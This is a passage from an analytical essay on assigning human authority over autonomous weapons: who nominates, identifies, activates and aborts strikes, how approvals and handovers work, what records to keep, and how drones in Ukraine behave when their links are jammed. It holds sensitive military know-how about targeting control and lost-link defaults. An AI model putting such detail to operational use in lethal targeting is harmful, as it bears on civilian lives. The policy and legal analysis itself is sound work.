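The staff should write down, for each post, what its holder can see at the moment, how old that information is, and whom the holder can reach. The list should have separate entries for the target, the people near it, the approaches and the friendly troops. In the village, it would show that the patrol leader can cover only the road and the controller only the yard.

The list should also include how busy each person is. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, proposed software for one operator supervising about a dozen drones around a simulated airbase. It would estimate the operator's workload from recent commands and alarms, and ask less of the operator when the mission became more demanding. They had not yet built this part, but the idea also applies to requests between people. For example, a patrol leader under fire can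 probably answer "Is anyone on the road?" but probably can't fill in a ten-line form.

### Give each power to a named post

Anyone may nominate a target, but people can mistake a nomination for permission to attack. In American practice, a short radio briefing to a special operations gunship counts as permission to fire, while a very similar one to a helicopter in close air support does not. Controllers can add "at my command" to prevent misunderstanding. Orders for an autonomous weapon need to distinguish nomination from permission just as plainly, especially if the patrol leader nominates targets by tapping a map, because a mark on a shared screen should never count as permission.

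Positive identification should go to whoever can tell the target from similar objects nearby, whatever their rank. Judging civilian harm requires more sources, so the commander should usually do it, provided the staff asks the patrol first.

The power to activate the weapon is the hardest to assign. If the target area may change within seconds and the near operator can see all of it, the near operator should usually activate the weapon. If the near operator can see only part of the area, the distant controller has the better claim to this power, and can also refuse a frightened patrol leader's request to activate the weapon.

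Giving several people the authority to abort an attack has few drawbacks. A patrol leader who is a poor choice to start an attack on the yard may still be the best person to stop it when a family appears on the road.

Nobody should hold a power they can't use. If the patrol leader has an abort button but can't tell when the weapon is about to strike, the button mostly shifts blame to the leader. Devitt applies the term "moral crumple zone" to such people, because they absorb blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

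### Choose how much one approval covers

Under per-strike approval, a person accepts each target before the weapon attacks it, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous in use. The approver can consider the latest facts but needs a working link to the weapon and enough time to review the target. If requests arrive every few seconds, the approver may start accepting them by reflex.

With approval per engagement, one decision covers a connected group of targets in one place for a short time, such as three mortars firing together at the patrol. This suits targets that would scatter if each needed separate approval. The person approving has to foresee what could happen around all three mortars.

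Approval per mission covers everything the weapon may attack before it returns or destroys itself. It frees people for other work, and it may be reasonable over empty sea or against a radar deep in a desert. Over a village, someone has to take responsibility for the attacks without knowing who will pass through in the next hour.

Work describes an option in between, in which designers build in points where the weapon waits while a person reviews its status and decides whether to stop, continue or change the plan. A commander could approve an engagement against three mortars but require such a check before any strike near a house. Work opposes making supervision compulsory in every case, partly because commanders might then turn to unguided weapons that cause more harm. This objection, like Singapore's air defence example in Geneva, is a stronger argument against a universal rule than against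 checks on a weapon that circles over a village.

### What Type 3 control takes for granted

An approval that covers several strikes looks much like Type 3 control, but Type 3 clearance goes to a crew who can notice that the scene has changed and refuse to strike.

Suppose the controller permits attacks on trucks carrying mortars in the fields north of the village, and a funeral procession, which nobody had thought to mention, walks past one of the trucks. A pilot who saw the mourners would probably hold off and ask, but an autonomous weapon would attack if the truck matched its target description and its programming didn't account for people nearby.

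Narrower limits restore some of this protection, because less can change in five minutes over one field than in an hour over the whole district. But limits don't adjust to events, so if the procession enters that field in the third minute, a tight limit protects the mourners no more than a loose one.

An observer with abort authority can restore much more, if the observer sees the mourners, knows that the weapon is about to strike, and can stop it in time. Suppose the weapon signals its choice of target 20 seconds before impact, an observer needs 5 seconds to recognise a problem, and an abort command takes 2 seconds to work. A patrol leader who can abort directly would need 7 seconds. A patrol leader who first has to spend 12 seconds explaining the problem to the controller by radio would need 19. A controller working alone from video that is 10 seconds old would need 17. Any of them might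 succeed, but the second would have only 1 second to spare and the third only 3.

Another difference is that an autonomous weapon still attacks if its observer is distracted, whereas a distracted pilot doesn't drop the bomb. The battalion can reverse this default by requiring the observer to confirm every minute, or before each strike, that the weapon may continue. This restores much of what the pilot contributed, but some attacks will lapse because the observer was busy.

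Other substitutes are less effective than they seem. Raising the confidence threshold for an attack won't help with a scene the software wasn't built to recognise. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs as an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence. A second program trained on the same pictures may make the same mistake. A list of forbidden targets protects only what someone knew to include, so it can cover a school but would miss a funeral that nobody knew about.

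A pilot can also doubt the order itself, for instance because the village doesn't match the briefing. A weapon can't, and an observer who knows only the abort procedure may not think to do so. The closest substitute is a second person who checks the weapon's limits against the map before activation.

### State what transfers authority

The order should name the events that end a person's authority. For example, that person may lose sight of the target area, stop answering the radio, or become too busy to watch. The target may leave the area, or the video may become older than the commander allows. These events are better triggers than a time limit alone, but permission should also have a time limit, particularly after a loss of contact.

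A handover can leave each person believing the other is watching. To prevent this, the outgoing holder should say what they can no longer see, and the incoming holder should describe what they see now before accepting. Until the incoming holder accepts, nobody has the authority to activate the weapon, and a weapon that is already searching should stop. Some opportunities to attack will be lost, as they are under the similar rule in close air support for changing the type of control.

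Saget and colleagues distinguish authority over a task from authority to choose how the task is done, for example manually, automatically, or automatically with a human veto. The village order therefore has to specify who may switch from approval per strike to approval per engagement. A workable rule is that anyone with abort authority may demand closer control, but only the commander may loosen it. The patrol leader could then insist that a person approve the next target, but the controller couldn't start a free search just to avoid repeated approvals.

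### Decide whose refusal counts

Requiring two people to approve a target should reduce mistakes. If each person wrongly approves 10 percent of unlawful targets and their errors are independent, both will approve only 1 percent of those targets.

Requiring a second approval also means refusing more lawful targets. If each approver wrongly refuses 10 percent of lawful targets, both will approve only 81 percent of them (90 percent of 90 percent), so wrongful refusals rise from 10 to 19 percent. Out of 1,000 proposed targets, of which 900 are lawful, two approvers would let through 1 unlawful attack instead of 10, but refuse 171 lawful ones instead of 90. In the village, a refusal may leave the patrol under fire, but people can look at the target again, whereas they can't reverse a strike.

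Two approvals are no better than one if the second person sees only what the first has seen and therefore always reaches the same answer.

| How often the second person judges independently | Unlawful targets that both approve | Lawful targets that at least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 percent | 19 percent |
| Half the time | 5.5 percent | 14.5 percent |
| Never | 10 percent | 10 percent |

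Even half-shared judgement is more than five times as dangerous as independent judgement. Two officers watching the same video may be near the bottom row, where judgement is most shared. A patrol leader on a roof and a controller with a drone may be nearer the top, and they can keep their judgements independent if each describes the target before hearing the other's description.

Two people may also take less care because each relies on the other. But if their errors stayed independent, the pair would do as badly as one careful person only if each approved about 32 percent of unlawful targets, over three times as many as before.

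An alternative is to let one person start an attack and let anyone stop it. Pilots already do something similar. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, any participant can call off an attack by saying "abort" three times, unless they have agreed on a code instead. A code makes it harder for an enemy on the radio to stop the attack, but a soldier who never learned the code can't use it.

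This rule is faster than requiring two approvals because the attack can go ahead without a second answer, but that also means silence counts as consent. If the second person can see the target and reach the weapon only half the time, the result is the same as in the middle row of the table. "Anyone may stop" is therefore better used in addition to an independent identification than in place of one.

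The order must also specify who can overrule a refusal. If the controller thinks the truck is the wrong one, the commander's rank is not evidence that the controller is mistaken, so a refusal based on factual doubt should stand until someone offers new information. The commander may overrule a subordinate who thinks the target isn't worth a missile, since that is a question of military value. After any abort, the people involved should start again from identification, because the scene may have changed.

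### Keep records that someone can investigate

Deveraux wants investigators with technical expertise to examine every case in which an autonomous weapon behaves unexpectedly. He also proposes a database of mishaps, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety, so that designers, trainers and users learn from them. He thinks a mishap needn't end a commander's career.

This is a good start, but investigators first have to know that something happened. Deveraux acknowledges that in some of his scenarios a weapon might strike without anyone noticing. Records should therefore begin at activation and cover every flight, including those that end without a strike.

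Which records to keep depends on what could have gone wrong. Work's list of causes includes faulty design, inadequate testing, poor training, bad intelligence, misidentification, malfunction and enemy interference. Investigators need to know what each person was told and what each person saw to tell bad intelligence from misidentification, and they need the weapon's own log to tell a malfunction from interference. A weapon that destroys itself on impact has to send that log to someone beforehand.

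For each attack, the battalion should record the limits, who held each power, the time of every approval, refusal and handover, and the age of the information behind each one. It should also record what the commander was shown. Devitt argues that commanders can't be truly responsible for a decision if someone gave them only part of the relevant facts. If a staff officer left the patrol's warning out of the briefing, the record should show the omission.

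Most of this record-keeping has to be automatic, because a patrol leader under fire won't take notes. Recording the radio and the screens would cover much of it. According to Devitt, Australia's system of control for weapons already requires an auditable trail of decisions. A copy should go to someone outside the battalion, since the people who made the decisions have an interest in how the record reads.

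### An allocation for the patrol

Suppose the patrol leader has climbed onto a barn roof at the edge of the village and can see both the yard and the road. The leader is qualified for the weapon and can abort it directly. The mortar truck keeps moving between the yard and the lane beside it, and the farm truck is still parked by the white wall.

| Decision | Who holds it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
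| Limits | Commander | Only a truck carrying a mortar; the yard and 50 metres of lane; five minutes; one strike |
| Nomination | Anyone | It never counts as permission to attack |
| Positive identification | Patrol leader and controller | Each describes the truck before hearing the other |
| Civilian harm | Commander, with the legal adviser | After asking the patrol who is in the yard and the nearest house |
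| Activation | Patrol leader | After both identifications and the commander's approval |
| Scope of approval | Commander | One engagement; the patrol leader confirms every minute that the search may continue |
| Abort | Patrol leader, controller and commander | No reasons needed at the time |
| Disagreement | Whoever refuses | A refusal about facts stands until there is new information |
| Transfer | Patrol leader to controller | If the leader loses sight of the yard, the search ends and the controller must accept before anyone plans another attack |
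| Records | Battalion headquarters | Automatic recording of radio, screens and weapon log, with a copy sent outside the battalion |

The patrol leader activates the weapon here because the leader can see every vehicle that it could attack. The search area is small for the same reason. If it extended to the market, the leader would be vouching for streets that nobody on the roof can see. If the truck stopped moving, there would be little reason to use an autonomous search, because a person could select the truck directly.

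In an otherwise identical case, mortar fire drives the patrol leader off the roof and back into the ditch. The leader can still hear the mortar and see the road, but can no longer see the yard. If the weapon is already searching, the leader should abort at once rather than wait for the view to return. Authority over any further attack is then divided as follows.

| Decision | Who holds it now | What has changed |
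|---|---|---|
| Limits | Commander | No autonomous search; only one stationary truck that the controller has selected |
| Nomination | Anyone | Nothing |
| Positive identification | Controller | The patrol can confirm by ear that a mortar is firing, but not which truck it is on |
| Civilian harm | Commander, with the legal adviser | A new decision, which allows for people in the yard whom the delayed video doesn't yet show |
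| Activation | Controller | Only after describing the yard and accepting the handover |
| Scope of approval | Commander | One strike on the selected truck |
| Abort | Patrol leader, controller and commander | The leader now watches only the road |
| Disagreement | Whoever refuses | If the controller is unsure which truck it is, nobody else can supply the answer |
| Transfer | Controller to patrol leader | If the leader regains the view, the commander must approve any new search |
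| Records | Battalion headquarters | Also the time when the leader lost sight of the yard and the time when the weapon stopped |

The patrol leader hasn't moved far and has the same rank and training as before. But the weapon is now activated from headquarters instead of the barn, and it may no longer choose a target. The leader keeps the authority to abort because the leader can still see the road from the ditch and the controller can't see it.

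The new allocation will sometimes prevent a lawful attack. If the truck drives off, the controller can't follow it reliably on video that is ten seconds old, and the patrol remains under fire. The commander needs another way to protect the patrol, such as smoke to cover its withdrawal, and should arrange it before the leader climbs onto the roof.

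## Setting limits for when contact is lost

The orders for the roof and the ditch both depend on somebody being able to contact the weapon. If the enemy jams its link to headquarters while it is searching the yard, the controller can lose the video and the power to abort at the same time. The controller could still stop the weapon as a precaution if only the video failed, or watch the yard and warn the patrol if only the abort command failed.

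Jamming is also a main reason for giving weapons autonomy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a weapon that needs its operator is useless without a link. The group adds that the risk of unintended attacks is highest when nobody can recall the weapon. It wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Once the link has failed, nobody can use those five seconds, so a commander would have to waive the rule or forgo the attack.

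### What drones in Ukraine do without a link

There is fairly good evidence that drones have finished attacks on targets that a person chose. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reported in June that some drones could home in on a target after losing contact with their operators, but could not tell targets apart by themselves. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian strike in November 2025 in which an operator selected a probable Russian tank, the link failed, and the drone completed the attack. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, relaying a Reuters report, quotes a pilot who may be describing the same strike. He hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away and said he could not have done so without the software.

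Russian practice seems similar. An expert quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that Russian operators still choose the target, while their drones can increasingly pursue it alone.

Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, reports that this capability reached short-range drones in Ukraine on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, found that Russian jamming had not kept pace by mid-2026. But one Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that the targeting software his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly, though his remark is undated and may describe an older version. According to Salon's article, there are no reliable estimates of the number of such drones, though the drones appear to be a small share of the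 millions both sides have used. Nobody can work out a success rate from the hits that pilots describe without knowing how many attacks failed.

The evidence for drones that search for their own targets is weaker, and the best of it comes from wreckage. Ukrainian analysts examined the Russian V2U and found a computer suited to selecting targets after launch. According to Salon, versions recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that would suggest an operator controlled them. If so, nobody could have called them back. Analysts can tell from wreckage what a drone was able to do, but not whether it chose the target of a particular attack. The former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that chose its targets without a radio link. He gave no date for the strikes and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced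 the drone.

The most widely reported case rests on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said in June 2026 that ten drones had searched for and killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). People inferred the deaths from what piloted drones showed afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Salon also mentions reports that someone had preprogrammed the drones, which raises doubt about whether they selected the targets. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a link may leave no video or operator logs for investigators.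 Without such records, outsiders can hardly check a developer's claims either.

Some Ukrainian practice is hard to classify. The defence ministry described long-range drones that an operator flies to a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Whether a person has already chosen a target within that grid matters a great deal, but the ministry's description leaves this unclear.

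Salon reports that Ukraine's rules require people to verify targets in the "final stages of interception". If a drone loses its link and finishes the attack anyway, no one can verify its target at that stage. Letting drones finish attacks this way is common practice, and it breaks the rule unless a check made before the link failed is enough.

### Three permissions that can outlast contact

A commander can set a weapon to do one of three things after contact is lost: finish its attack on a particular object, attack objects of a specified class in a specified area, or do nothing further. These options differ in how much a person has already decided.

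If a weapon that loses contact may only finish attacking one object, a person has already identified that object and weighed the harm around it. Nobody can revise those judgements, but they concern a specific target in a specific place, such as a truck in a yard, and may need to hold for only a few seconds. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on to a chosen target. The Pentagon's 2012 directive similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing contact.

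This permission can turn into a wider one by accident. If the mortar truck passes behind a barn and the weapon starts tracking a farm truck on the other side, it has in effect selected a new target. The order should therefore end the permission as soon as the weapon loses track of the object. A narrow permission also does not correct an operator's bad choice of target. In July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Salon, operators had chosen the station and the software only picked the exact point to hit.

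If a weapon may attack any object of a given type in an area, people have approved only a description, a place and a period. They have not identified a particular target, such as a truck, or considered who is standing beside it, and nobody can do so after contact is lost. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide a weapon to the target area before it searches alone. He warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Guiding the weapon to the area reduces the risk that it searches the wrong village, but does not reduce the risk that it picks the wrong truck once it arrives.

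An order to do nothing further once contact is lost doesn't depend on earlier judgements about targets still being correct. The commander has decided in advance that forgoing the attack is acceptable, but that decision can also go out of date, for instance if the mortar crew finds the patrol's range and the patrol can't withdraw.

### Does a weapon nobody can recall breach the duty to cancel?

Suppose the commander activates the weapon at noon, its link fails at 12:02, and the patrol reports the family with the handcart at 12:04. The commander now knows about the family but cannot stop the weapon.

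On one view, a commander who knowingly activates a weapon that nobody can recall has already breached the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack. Someone who gives up the means of stopping an attack shouldn't be able to argue later that stopping it was impossible. Because the duty continues after launch, the ICRC concludes that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. A timer, for example, can't detect a handcart entering the target area.

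The opposing view is that limits set beforehand can satisfy the duty. Customary law requires only what is feasible, and Britain's declaration confines the duty to people with the practical possibility of stopping the attack. Artillery is lawful even though gunners can't recall a shell. According to SIPRI (2023), states seem to agree that existing law lets people use autonomous functions, within limits, to help carry out their judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions. On this view, a commander who restricts the weapon to a place and period in which nothing important is likely to change has already dealt with the need to cancel.

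The second view is stronger on whether activation is itself a breach. Even the ICRC allows for weapons that users can't stop, provided the weapons can effectively destroy or neutralise themselves and have a backup that deactivates them. It cites a 1907 treaty that requires naval mines to become harmless when their users lose control of them. Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour.

But the comparison with a shell gets weaker as the search gets longer, because more can change before the weapon strikes. With no one able to abort the strike, only the limits set in advance can guard against those changes. The ICRC doesn't accept a self-destruct timer as proof that a commander took all feasible precautions. If a weapon that someone could recall would have achieved the same aim, the battalion may have been obliged to choose it.

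It also matters whether the commander expected the jamming. If links over this district fail on half of all flights, the commander can't know which flights will keep theirs, and should approve an attack only if it would be lawful even if nobody could stop it. If the failure was a surprise, the commander may have acted lawfully even though the patrol's warning came too late to use.

### Working out an expiry time

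A limit set beforehand needs a number. One way to find it is to ask how soon a civilian could reach the area:

longest permission = distance to the nearest civilians ÷ their fastest plausible speed

Suppose the nearest civilians are 1 kilometre from the edge of the search area. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second would arrive in about 12 minutes, and a car at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) in about 67 seconds. If a usable road leads into the area, the permission should last no more than 67 seconds. A 12-minute limit is defensible only if something keeps vehicles out.

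Even 67 seconds is too long, because the weapon can hurt people some distance from its target. If it can hurt people 100 metres away, the car has only 900 metres to cover, which takes 60 seconds. That time must also be counted from when someone last saw the area, rather than from when the link failed. If the controller's final picture was 10 seconds old when the link failed, 50 seconds remain. A weapon that takes 20 seconds to dive must therefore begin its last attack within 30 seconds of losing contact. For people on foot, the same corrections leave about 10 minutes.

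The battalion can also choose how long the weapon should search and calculate the clear distance that requires. To let the weapon begin attacks for five minutes without supervision, it would need no cars within about 5 kilometres or, if people could arrive only on foot, no one within about 560 metres. That may be possible in a desert or on an abandoned stretch of front. In the village, a family lives 50 metres from the yard, which leaves no time for unsupervised attacks.

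The calculation leaves out undetected civilians. Suppose five families are sheltering in the search area, and surveillance has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of missing at least one family is about 41 percent. Shortening the permission from five minutes to 30 seconds would not change that chance, although it would give the weapon less time to hit something near the families.

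The calculation also does not cover people and vehicles whose status can change on the spot. The mortar crew could surrender, or unload the mortar and return the truck to the farmer. The farm truck was inside the area from the start, so the weapon could mistake it for the target in the first second. Friendly troops can also walk into the area. An expiry time based on travel is therefore an upper limit on the permission, and these other risks may justify a much shorter permission or none at all.

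### What the weapon should do when the link fails

The commander must also decide what the weapon does when contact fails or its permission runs out.

| Default | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | The force loses the attack but may keep the weapon | Low, if the weapon can return and land safely |
| Wait without permission to attack | The target may escape, and the enemy may shoot the weapon down | Low while it waits, but higher if someone resumes the attack on an old picture |
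| Disable itself | The force loses both the attack and the weapon | Depends on where it comes down and whether the warhead is safe |
| Continue | Lowest, if it has the right target | Often limited for an object chosen seconds earlier, but high for a search among houses |

If a weapon is set to withdraw, wait or disable itself when it loses contact, an enemy who knows this can stop an attack just by jamming the link. This is a serious problem in Ukraine. The Gaze reports that jamming has made thousands of drones crash early, so commanders there have good reason to want weapons that carry on. But if a weapon carries on, the enemy's jamming determines when human supervision ends, and that may be when the street is full of people.

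After losing contact, a weapon can wait safely only if it no longer has permission to attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian drones that lie beside supply routes until a possible target approaches. These drones are connected by cable, so an operator may still control them. A weapon that waited this way without contact and could still attack would work much like a mine.

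A weapon that disables itself after losing contact can still kill someone if it falls on a house or leaves a live warhead in a field. The commander therefore needs to choose where it comes down as well as when.

A person should choose what a weapon does by default when it loses contact. An executive at KrattWorks, a drone maker, said in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* that its drone can make its own decisions "somewhat", by returning home or flying on until it regains satellite navigation. He was talking about losing navigation, not the operator's link. For an armed drone, the two options carry very different risks to civilians, and a commander who leaves the choice to software may not know which risk they have accepted.

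A combination would work better for the village than any single default. If the weapon is already diving on a truck that the controller selected, it may finish the attack. If it is still searching, it should leave the village and wait over empty ground without permission to attack, then disable itself there if contact doesn't return. If contact does return, the controller starts again from identification. This arrangement again mainly disadvantages the patrol.

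### Handing the abort to the patrol

The patrol is only 800 metres from the village, so a short-range link might still reach the weapon after the link to headquarters has failed. The patrol leader could then stop the weapon, but the battalion has to arrange this before the attack. Once the link has failed, the battalion can't send the weapon a new order, and jamming may have cut off the patrol's radio as well.

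In both allocations for the village, the patrol leader shares the power to abort with the controller and the commander. If contact with headquarters fails, only the leader can use it. This is a safeguard if the leader is on the barn roof and can see the yard and the road. A leader in the ditch sees only the road, and could stop the weapon for the handcart but not for a child in the yard. The permission the weapon keeps after contact is lost should therefore cover only what the leader can see.

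Taking over also puts the patrol in danger. Ukrainian military sources reported in early 2026 that Russian forces were hunting drone operators, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Transmitting can reveal where the patrol is, and the leader has to stay where the target area is visible when it might be safer to leave. If the weapon stops whenever the leader fails to confirm that it may continue, the enemy can stop the attack by killing the leader, which gives them a stronger reason to go after the patrol. That rule is still better for civilians, because if the weapon carried on without confirmation, the leader's death would remove the last person who could protect the family on the road.

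The leader also takes on legal risk, because the duty to stop an unlawful attack, which three people shared a minute earlier, now falls on the leader alone, under mortar fire. The commander can make this fairer by giving the leader only the power to abort, with no duty to find targets or extend the search, and by recording what the leader could see. If the patrol has to withdraw, the weapon's permission should end before the patrol leaves.

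Many attacks have no patrol nearby. The pilot's side may have had nobody near the apparent tank 20 kilometres away, and a drone sent 200 kilometres is even less likely to have a friendly observer. In those attacks, no near operator can take over, so the commander has to rely on the target chosen before the link failed, a short time limit, and a default that stops the weapon.
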